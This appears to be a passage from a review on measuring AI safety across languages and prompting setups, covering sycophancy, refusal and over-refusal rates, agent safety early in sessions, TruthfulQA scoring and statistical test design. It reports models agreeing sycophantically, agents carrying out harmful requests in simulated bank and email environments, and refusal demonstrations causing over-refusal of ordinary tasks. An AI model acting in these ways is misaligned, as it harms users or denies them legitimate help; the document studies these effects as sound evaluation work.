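Every model favoured the agreeing answer more often in the least-covered languages than in the high-resource ones. Sarvam-M, whose training focused on Indian languages, did as well in the low-resource group (which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu) as in the high-resource group, but far worse in the least-covered languages. Training in a language therefore seems to help, although the experiment did not vary training directly.

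Scoring fixed answers avoids counting bad grammar as unsafe behaviour, because a model that writes broken Khmer still assigns a probability to each answer. But the method doesn't completely isolate safety from fluency, although Shah and colleagues say it does. A model that understood no Khmer might favour either answer for accidental reasons and score around 50%. Most of the figures in the last column are closer to 50% than those in the first, so part of the increase may be growing confusion rather than a stronger tendency to agree.

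Confusion would also explain why the topic hardly mattered. Qwen's rate was 18.2 points higher in the least-covered languages than in high-resource ones on neutral topics, and 19.8 points higher on safety-critical topics. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training gives dangerous topics no extra protection, which is also possible. But random choice is a poor explanation for the most extreme results, in which several models favoured the agreeing answer on safety-critical topics more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

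The method also doesn't show what a user would read. Suppose the agreeing answer has an average log-probability of −4.0 and the declining answer −4.1. The test records sycophancy, but both answers are improbable, and the model's own reply might resemble neither. It might be an unfinished sentence, an answer in English, or a warning followed by harmful details. Replies of this last kind were the main cause of disagreement in the joint exercise, and comparing two prepared answers cannot reveal them.

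Shah and colleagues also link sycophancy to how many tokens a model needs for an average word. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy was more common in languages that need more tokens per word. They call this causal evidence, but they only compared existing models and languages. The score also depends on token count because it is divided by $N$. When a script breaks into many small pieces, some are easy to predict from the ones before, which could raise one answer's average more than the other's. The link may therefore come partly from how sycophancy is measured.

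### What Anthropic publishes for its own models

Most of these studies test small models, many of them from 2024. Developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, give safety figures for much stronger ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes single-turn tests covering 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The company ran them once without a system prompt and once with the one used on Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot.

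| Claude Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: reply did not assist the harm | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests: model refused | 0% | 0.34% |

These figures pool all seven languages. If each language had an equal share of the prompts, 94.67% could mean the same rate in every language, or 100% in six languages and 62.7% in the seventh. The over-refusal figure of 0%, however, means that the rate was at or very near zero in all seven.

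A hidden gap that large is unlikely. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's overall rate on harmful requests was 97.84%, with minimal differences between the same seven languages. Its over-refusal rate was close to zero in each.

The seven languages include none of the low-resource languages in which Aziz and colleagues found the lowest refusal rates. The tests may also be too easy to separate strong models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic added 140,000 harder prompts, half harmful and half harmless, but ran them only in English. Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of the harmless prompts and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50%, so these prompts could still expose over-refusal in a fairly recent model.

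## Do demonstrations and earlier turns change measured safety behaviour?

Demonstrations and earlier turns can change a model's safety score by tens of points, even when they contain nothing about safety. Whether the score rises or falls depends on the model and on what the test counts as a failure. Nearly all of this evidence comes from English prompts, so we can infer little from it about whether the gap between languages changes too.

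### Refusing a multiple-choice question

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLawBench*, tested 20 models on 24,860 multiple-choice questions about the law in mainland China and Hong Kong. One question asks what to do about a bill for goods that the recipient never ordered. The researchers designed the wrong options to be illegal, and they ran the test with zero to five demonstrations. These are the scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024:

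| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 80.5 | 78.1 | 81.5 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 81.5 |

Claude refused far fewer questions with two demonstrations than with one, and its accuracy rose by 3.4 points, or about 850 questions. Cao and colleagues conclude that the new answers were wrong, because the gain was small for such a large drop in refusals. This is plausible but hard to check, because they show the number of refusals only in a chart. The second demonstration may also have changed answers to questions that Claude had already answered with one.

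Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal counts as an error. A model can therefore score higher just by guessing where it used to refuse. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 72 of 100 four-option questions correctly, gets 16 wrong and refuses 12. With demonstrations, it guesses on those 12 and gets 3 right, which raises its accuracy from 72% to 75%.

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy | Share without illegal advice |
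|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without demonstrations | 72 | 16 | 12 | 72% | 84% |
| With demonstrations | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 75% |

Accuracy rises by 3 points, although the model's legal knowledge is unchanged and it recommends something illegal 25 times instead of 16. A tester who counted refusals as safe would report a 9-point fall in safety from the same replies.

One demonstration lowered some models' scores in Cao and colleagues' table, although they write that every model improved. Claude lost 2.4 points, Google's Gemma 2 2B lost 2.2 and the older Vicuna 7B lost 8.1, while Qwen2.5 3B gained 5.2. Refusals did not fall in every model. GPT-4o refused about as often with demonstrations as without them, and Vicuna 7B refused more often.

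### Choosing and judging answers

The effect of demonstrations can also differ between two safety tasks built from the same requests. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) gave 13 models, all since superseded, two tasks for each of 1,442 harmful requests. In one, the model chose between a reply that refused the request and one that helped with it. In the other, the model judged whether a single reply was safe.

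The table shows the failure rates (%) of four of the models with a direct question, with three demonstrations and with chain of thought.

| Model | Choosing: direct, demonstrations, chain of thought | Judging: direct, demonstrations, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.3, 12.5, 13.9 | 7.7, 6.1, 11.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.5, 24.7, 8.4 | 15.1, 11.3, 15.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.1, 23.4, 78.4 | 43.0, 15.6, 68.2 |
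| Llama 2 7B | 56.2, 50.8, 64.4 | 26.7, 34.7, 43.6 |

Demonstrations helped 8 of the 13 models at choosing and 10 at judging. With demonstrations, GPT-4 Turbo failed almost four times as often at choosing but less often at judging. Chain-of-thought prompting made 11 models worse at choosing and 12 worse at judging.

Llama 2 13B failed on 31.6% of the choices, but nearly half of those failures were refusals to do the task rather than errors of judgement. Llama 3 8B's direct failure rate of 66.1% is worse than guessing between two options, so its large gain from demonstrations may not mean it got better at recognising harm.

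Neither task shows what a model does when a user makes the harmful request directly. Without demonstrations, all 13 models gave harmful replies to direct requests less than 3% of the time, but Mou and colleagues' comparison of prompt types does not include direct requests with demonstrations. Dai and Patel (2026) studied that case in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* and found that demonstrations of compliance can make a model refuse harmful requests more or less often, depending on the model.

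### Agents at the start of a session

An agent with access to someone's email or bank account may carry out many tasks in one session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, June 2026) reported that agents were much more likely to carry out a harmful request if it was the first task in the session.

The researchers built 16 simulated environments, including a bank account, an email inbox and a hospital records system, and wrote 400 harmful requests for them. Each request came after 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a balance, which the agent carried out with its tools. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged from the full record whether the agent had taken, or meant to take, a harmful action. The safety rate is the share of requests in which the agent did neither, averaged over three runs.

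| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 57.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 79.1 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.8 |

All seven models were between 9 and 52 points safer after 20 tasks. The ranking also changed. Qwen3 4B was 9.0 points behind Qwen3.5 9B at the start of a session and 5.1 points ahead after 20 tasks.

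To find the cause, Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the earlier conversation. Compared with a history of blank turns, adding only the task requests raised the safety rate by 17 points on average, and adding only the agent's replies raised it by 8. They hypothesise that a run of ordinary tasks gets the model to behave like a careful agent.

A general drop in tool use would prevent harmful and useful actions alike, but it doesn't explain the main result. With the agent's real replies in the history, Llama 3.1 8B's safety rate on AgentHarm, another test of harmful agent tasks, rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its accuracy on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, also rose, from 79.6% to 87.3%. Tool use did drop in one variant, where the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with short agreeable sentences. After 20 such turns, the safety rate rose from 34.7% to 91.5%, but API-Bank accuracy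 fell from 78.9% to 50.4%.

The single-turn refusal tests in different languages all start with no earlier conversation. For agents like those Sun and colleagues tested, these tests underestimate how safely the model behaves later in a session. They are still the right tests for deliberate misuse, because anyone can open a new session. The study covered only agents with tools, and only open models, so it is unknown whether ordinary chat shows the same effect.

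One recommendation is to have an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before people use it. A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests also helped, raising Llama 3.3 70B's starting rate from 23.6% to 60.6%, though the rate still rose to 87.9% after 20 tasks. For Qwen3.5 9B, the same instruction nearly eliminated the difference between the starting rate (78.6%) and the rate after 20 tasks (78.8%).

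### Showing a model how to refuse

Sun and colleagues also tried filling the history with harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal. After 20 of these demonstrations, the models' safety rates on the main test were between 90% and 99%, higher than when the history contained ordinary tasks.

This had drawbacks. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing no ordinary tasks to refusing 14.8% of them, and Llama 3.3 70B went from 0.6% to 12.8%. Although the demonstrations showed perfect behaviour, Qwen3 30B's safety rate on AgentHarm dropped from 63% to 22%, perhaps because the refusals confused it.

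The wording of the refusals matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026), Kim and Kim gave base models five demonstrations, three of ordinary requests and two about safety. The safety answers contained a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", an explanation of why the request was dangerous, or both. Kim and Kim then measured how often the models answered harmless requests from XSTest and harmful requests from AdvBench.

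| Model | Safety answers contain | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal and explanation | 52% | 4% |
| | Refusal only | 58% | 6% |
| | Explanation only | 81% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal and explanation | 49% | 0% |
| | Refusal only | 52% | 0% |
| | Explanation only | 72% | 0% |

Removing a stock sentence from two demonstrations raised the share of harmless requests that Llama answered by 29 percentage points, with little change for harmful requests. A tester who saw only the first row might blame the model for over-refusal that came largely from the prompt. The experiment has no condition without safety demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether including them raises or lowers over-refusal.

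The repetition of a refusal may matter more than its meaning. When Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama on safety answers containing only explanations, it answered 71% of the harmless requests. When each of those answers started with "Thank you for asking!", it answered 44%, close to the 39% with stock refusals.

### The examples in TruthfulQA

Truthfulness tests have a similar problem. *TruthfulQA* (2021), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, is one of the best known. It has 817 questions, such as why chameleons change colour, that a popular misconception could lead someone to answer wrongly. The paper describes the test as zero-shot, but the test often comes with a fixed set of examples.

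The usual prompt for TruthfulQA contains six questions with answers, which *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces in full. Most are factual questions, such as where the 1992 Olympics took place, but one is about the square root of a banana, with the answer "I have no comment." The prompt is few-shot by the number of demonstrations, and can be called zero-shot only in the sense that none of its examples come from the test itself.

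*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large early comparison of models, used five examples from TruthfulQA itself, though it noted that the dataset was meant for zero-shot use. Unlike ordinary trivia, such examples can show a model that it is being asked trick questions. Two published TruthfulQA scores may therefore come from quite different tests.

Calvo Figueras and colleagues had professionals translate TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, and also translated the six examples into each language. They tested six base and six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. One judge model classified each answer as truthful or not and, for base models, another classified it as informative or not. The first three rows below are their averages, and the last is an estimate from those averages.

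| | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned: truthful | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Base: truthful | 46.3 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 42.1 |
| Base: informative | 94.0 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 93.5 |
| Base: truthful and informative | 40.3 | 33.0 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 35.6 |

The base models look more truthful in Galician than in English, but only because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer. If $T$ is the share of truthful answers and $I$ the share of informative ones, and every uninformative answer counts as truthful, then the share that are both is

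$$T - (1 - I)$$

With this correction, Galician goes from 7.8 points ahead of English to 4.6 points behind. The correction is rough, because some uninformative answers may have been judged untruthful, but it agrees with Calvo Figueras and colleagues' explanation of the odd result.

The banana example is an obvious possible cause, since it contains the phrase that inflated the scores. But the same example was in all five prompts, and the base models seldom gave such answers in English or Basque. If it was the cause, its effect must have depended on the language, which would be a shot-by-language interaction in a truthfulness test. Calvo Figueras and colleagues never ran the test without the example, so this explanation remains a guess.

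The example seems to matter less for instruction-tuned models, which rarely gave empty answers. Machine-translated questions changed these models' average score in each language by no more than a point, so translation quality doesn't explain their language gap. The scoring method mattered more. English led Galician by 9.4 points when the judge model scored the answers, but trailed it by 0.5 when scores were based on the probability the models gave to the true answers on a fixed list. The judge model's scores agreed better with people's judgments than the probability scores did.

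### Demonstrations, language and safety together

No published study appears to vary both the demonstrations and the language while measuring refusal, over-refusal, sycophancy or truthfulness. The nearest ones each leave something out:

| Study | Demonstrations or earlier turns | Languages compared | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 0 to 5 | None | Accuracy and refusal |
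| Sun and colleagues | 0 to 20 earlier tasks | None | Harmful actions |
| Calvo Figueras and colleagues | The same 6 throughout | 5 | Truthfulness |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | None | 12 | Refusal and over-refusal |
| Choenni and Shutova | 0 or 5 | 14 | Agreement with survey answers |

Choenni and Shutova's study is the closest in design, but a change in a model's opinions about religion or family is weak evidence of whether it will refuse a dangerous request.

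Al Sahili and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, prompted without demonstrations, refused 94.0% of one set of harmful requests in English and 74.0% in Turkish. Nobody has shown whether demonstrations would widen or narrow this 20-point gap.

The English results suggest that safety scores in other languages also depend on the prompting regime, since a model can guess instead of refusing, or copy a stock phrase, in any language. The direction of the change is much harder to predict. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the models with the lowest initial safety rates gained the most from earlier tasks. If languages followed the same pattern, a few ordinary turns would narrow the gap between Turkish and English. But that pattern comes from comparing models rather than languages, and a model that starts at 5.7% has far more room to improve than one that starts at 82.9%.

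The effect of demonstrations is even harder to predict in languages that a model writes badly. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's replies in Dahir's Somali test were unclear, and Somali demonstrations might make many of them coherent. Some could then become refusals and others usable help with harmful requests, so the refusal and compliance rates could both rise.

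## How can a comparison separate the effect of prompting from the effect of language?

A tester can separate the two effects by asking a model the same questions in each language under several prompting setups, changing one part of the prompt at a time. Running every combination is practical for one benchmark, but getting a large enough sample is harder. A sample of 250 questions is enough to detect a large gap between languages but usually too small to show that demonstrations changed that gap.

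### Choosing the regime

In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to decide why they are running a test before they choose prompts. The Network is a group of government AI bodies, and its advice mainly covers tests of ability.

To find out what a model can do in Swahili, a tester should look for the prompt that works best in Swahili, even if a different one works best in English. The search has to be equally thorough in both languages, and it has to use questions that are kept out of the final score. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. On MGSM, that would leave only 50 to 75 scored questions per language.

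A tester who wants to know how a product will respond to its users should copy the product's prompt, including any English instructions and examples. A test of whether a model is equally safe in two languages should use prompts with the same meaning in both, and it needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Any demonstrations should leave out refusals, because they would show the model the behaviour being tested.

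### Six prompts for each language

A small factorial design, meaning one that combines every option for one part of the prompt with every option for another, can serve all these purposes. The instruction is in English or the test language, and the demonstrations are absent, in English or in the test language. That makes six prompts, because a zero-shot prompt has no demonstration language to vary. English questions need only two, with and without demonstrations. These scores are invented:

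| Questions and instruction | No demonstrations | English demonstrations | Swahili demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili questions, English instruction | 60 | 66 | 72 |
| Swahili questions, Swahili instruction | 54 | 65 | 73 |
| English questions, English instruction | 84 | 86 | – |

Each comparison between neighbouring cells changes one thing:

| Change to the prompt for Swahili questions | Effect |
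|---|---|
| Swahili instruction instead of English, no demonstrations | 54 − 60 = −6 |
| Swahili instruction instead of English, Swahili demonstrations | 73 − 72 = +1 |
| English demonstrations instead of none, English instruction | 66 − 60 = +6 |
| Swahili demonstrations instead of English, English instruction | 72 − 66 = +6 |

The first effect could come from the model's weakness in Swahili or from a poor translation, so a native speaker should edit the instruction before the test. The third effect combines help with the arithmetic and help with the answer format. Counting, for each cell, the replies in which the scoring script finds no answer helps to separate the two.

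The fourth effect comes from the language of the demonstrations alone. It could arise because English is a poor choice for demonstrations or because any mismatch with the question's language lowers performance. Putting Swahili demonstrations before English questions would help distinguish these explanations.

When each prompt is written entirely in the language of its question, the gap between English and Swahili is 30 points without demonstrations and 13 with them, so the shot-by-language interaction is −17. When all the instructions are in English, the gap falls from 24 points to 14, and the interaction is −10. A tester who used only one instruction language for the Swahili questions would not see that the size of the interaction depends on that choice.

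In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in a fully crossed design, but used no demonstrations. They varied the language of the instruction, the text and the required reply among English, Spanish and Chinese, giving 27 combinations. Each model answered 90 short tasks, such as finding a meeting's final time after several changes, in every combination, for a total of 2,430 prompts. A reply succeeded only if its meaning, language and format were all correct.

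Average success varied by 11.3 points with the language of the reply, 2.9 with the language of the text and 1.8 with the language of the instruction. However, models succeeded 82.9% of the time when all three languages matched and 79.5% when only the instruction was in a different language. Much of this 3.4-point loss does not show in the averages for each instruction language, because each language matched the text and reply in some prompts and differed from them in others.

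The crossed design also showed that the effects of mismatches do not simply add up. Success was 69.4% when only the reply language differed and 70.5% when all three languages differed. Strict scoring accounts for part of the effect of the reply language, since a Spanish reply containing the English word "Room" counted as a failure. The three languages tested all have plenty of digital text, so the pattern may differ for a language with less, such as Swahili.

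### The same examples in several wordings

Demonstrations should have the same content in every language, as the mango and egg problems did, so that no language gets more helpful examples.

Tu and colleagues, who kept the content equal in this way, also drew a separate set of six examples for each test question, so one unlucky set cannot determine the whole result. But MGSM limits the variety of these sets because it has only eight demonstrations per language. There are 28 ways to choose six, and any two choices share at least four examples.

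The instruction needs several wordings for the same reason. Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu*, tried three on German multiple-choice questions:

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 50.4 | 48.2 | 46.0 |
| Second wording | 48.2 | 49.6 | 48.9 |
| Third wording | 51.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 |

Llama leads with the first wording and Gemma with the second, and they tie with the third. All nine percentages are consistent with a test of 139 questions, so the best and worst models would be only two questions apart with the second wording and twelve with the third. Chance could explain the changes in the models' order, which is another reason not to rank them using only one wording.

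A tester can vary the wording without collecting more answers by writing three equivalent instructions and rotating them across the questions, giving each question the same version in every language and cell. The average then depends less on any one phrasing. But each version gets only about 83 of MGSM's 250 questions, too few to measure small differences between wordings.

### How much could be chance?

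Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from all the questions it might have contained. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy on 250 questions, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 54% to 66%. On 10 questions, the size of the Monitor's automated samples, the standard error is 15.5 points and the interval runs from about 30% to 90%.

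Comparing two prompts on the same questions gives a more precise result than comparing their averages. Suppose that a model scores 60% with English demonstrations and 68% with Swahili ones on 250 Swahili problems:

| | Right with Swahili demonstrations | Wrong with Swahili demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Right with English demonstrations | 130 | 20 |
| Wrong with English demonstrations | 40 | 60 |

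McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two prompts gave different results. Here $b = 20$ questions went from right to wrong with the Swahili demonstrations and $c = 40$ went from wrong to right. If the prompts were equally good, those 60 questions should split about evenly. Tu and colleagues used the corrected version of the test:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(20-1)^2}{60} \approx 6.02$$

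The p-value is about 0.014, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time if the prompts were equally good. Treating the two scores as coming from different sets of questions gives a p-value of about 0.06. Pairing the scores by question helps because hard questions tend to be hard under both prompts, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. Here, pairing cuts the standard error of the 8-point gain from 4.3 points to 3.1.

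A test of the interaction needs more data because it compares two gains, each with its own error. Suppose that demonstrations also raise the English score by 2 points, with 10 questions going from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The standard error of that gain is 2.0 points. The gap has narrowed by 8 − 2 = 6 points, but if the errors in the two gains are independent, the standard error of that change is

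$$\sqrt{3.1^2 + 2.0^2} \approx 3.7$$

The 8-point gain in Swahili is statistically significant, but the 6-point narrowing of the gap isn't, because its confidence interval runs from a narrowing of about 13 points to a widening of about 1.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it is roughly

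$$n = \frac{7.85 \times V}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the effect and $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single question. With the numbers above, detecting the 8-point gain takes about 290 questions and detecting the 6-point interaction about 730. MGSM has 250, enough to detect an interaction of about 10 points.

A parallel benchmark, which has the same problems in both languages, can reduce the error in this comparison. For each problem, the tester subtracts the gain from demonstrations in Swahili from the gain in English, then calculates the standard error of those differences. Some of the error cancels if demonstrations help with the same problems in both languages. Sampling several answers to each question also reduces the error when the model's answers vary, but it doesn't remove the error from having few questions.

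Adding languages increases the number of answers without adding new problems. MGSM has 2,500 questions in ten languages, but they are translations of the same 250 problems. In Miller's calculation for Anthropic models, the standard error was 0.86 points when all 2,500 questions were treated as independent and 1.62 points when translations of the same problem were grouped. About 700 independent questions would give the larger error. The four-language averages in which two models swapped ranks also repeat problems across languages, so their 1,000 answers are weaker evidence than answers to 1,000 separate problems would be.

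One remedy is to group all versions of a question when estimating the error, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases. The paper also cites a finding that typical evaluation software underestimates standard errors by 40 to 60%.

Running many tests also produces false positives. Four comparisons in each of ten languages make 40 tests, of which about two would look significant at the 5% level if no effect existed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of 40 p-values to be below 0.00125. The p-value of 0.014 above would not pass. Choosing one main comparison before testing makes much of this correction unnecessary.

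Showing that a model is equally safe in two languages requires a different test, since failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The tester should decide in advance how large a gap would matter, say 5 percentage points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in both languages, the interval is about ±6.0 points with 100 separate requests per language and ±3.8 with 250, so only the larger test rules out a gap of 5 points.

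A statistical model can analyse all the cells together. The US standards agency NIST used such models, called generalized linear mixed models, on results from 22 language models. A simple version for this design is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{question} + \text{language} + \text{regime} + \text{language} \times \text{regime}$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. The last term is the interaction, measured in odds instead of percentage points, and the choice matters near 100%. If demonstrations raise Swahili from 50% to 60% and English from 90% to 93.1%, the gap narrows by 6.9 points, but the odds of a correct answer rise by half in both languages. A report should therefore give the raw scores as well.

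### The grader's prompt

When a judge model scores the replies, its prompt is also part of the regime. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (October 2026) compared nine ways of prompting four open judge models in 27 languages, on translation, summaries, question answering and arithmetic. The judges gave more than a million scores from 1 to 5, mostly to human-written reference answers, so a change in score came from the judge or its prompt.

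The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the prompting strategy 1.2%. The interaction between them explained 5.6%, because a prompt that raised one judge's scores could lower another's. Translating the grading instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3 27B's average by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse 32B's by 0.32. Aya's scores for Yoruba fell by 2.16 points, more than half the length of the scale.

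Gemma's gain is only weak evidence that it performs better with translated instructions than with English ones, because its scores were unusually low with the basic English prompt used as the baseline, and other English prompts raised them too. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, but a bad translation alone is unlikely to have caused Aya's drop in Yoruba, since Gemma's scores in that language rose by 0.76 and the scores of two Qwen judges hardly changed.

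Agreement with human scores also depended on which model was the judge. On translations involving African languages, Gemma's correlation with human scores was higher with translated instructions (0.46) than with English ones (0.41), while Aya's was lower (0.22 compared with 0.33).

The May 2026 study *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* concluded that English grading instructions were "not only sufficient but often preferable" for Spanish and Basque. The tasks and answers were in those languages, and the grading criteria were in English. When tested with English criteria, judges fine-tuned on English criteria reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for judges fine-tuned on translated criteria.

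That recommendation is based on narrow evidence. The judges were fine-tuned models from the Llama family, and the test resembled their training data. On a different test with human scores, most differences in correlation were marginal. English instructions are a reasonable starting point, but Gemma's results show why a tester should check that they work well with the judge being used.

The check needs human grades in every language. Kreutzer and colleagues compared four judge models against human preferences in 18 languages and found that the best judge varied by language. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) used an English prompt that named the target language, but their judges' scores for the same content still agreed poorly across languages.

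The judge and its prompt should stay the same for every combination of language and prompting method in the main comparison. The tester can then regrade the saved replies with a second judge prompt, which takes much less compute than generating new replies. If the gap between languages changes, the change comes from the judge's prompt.

### What to report and what it costs

Kreutzer and colleagues note that published MGSM results differ in the number of demonstrations, and they recommend releasing the exact prompts and the model's outputs. The International Network adds the model version, the provider and the settings. For a comparison across languages, a useful report would include:

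- **The prompts:** the full text in every language, including system prompts and label words, with the name of the translation system and who checked its work.
- **The demonstrations:** their number, language and content, and how the tester chose them.
- **The model:** its version, provider, sampling settings and reasoning effort.
- **The scoring:** the script, or the judge model and its prompt, with its agreement with people and the share of unusable replies in each language.
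- **The results:** scores for each language and regime, the number of questions, standard errors, and the values of $b$ and $c$ for each paired comparison.
- **The search:** how many prompts and comparisons the tester tried, including those left out of the main results.

The replies to individual questions are also worth publishing. A reader can repeat McNemar's test from $b$ and $c$, but a properly paired test of the interaction needs each question's result in all four cells.

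The six-prompt design has 62 cells for English and ten other languages. With MGSM's 250 questions in each cell, a model must give 15,500 answers if the tester rotates the wordings and example sets. Running three wordings and three example sets in full would take 108,000 answers per model.

The International Network has not settled what evaluators with little money should prioritise. A sensible minimum for each non-English language is zero-shot with an English instruction, zero-shot with an instruction in the test language, and few-shot with everything in the test language. With the two English cells, this requires 8,000 answers, about half as many as the rotated design. This set still measures the effect of the instruction's language and whether demonstrations in the test language change the gap.

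The minimum leaves out English demonstrations, so a company that uses them in its product has to add a cell for them. It also can't show whether in-language demonstrations help equally under both instructions. If even 8,000 answers are too many, it is better to drop languages than questions. Ten questions per cell would need only 320 answers, but each score near 60% would again have a standard error of 15.5 points.
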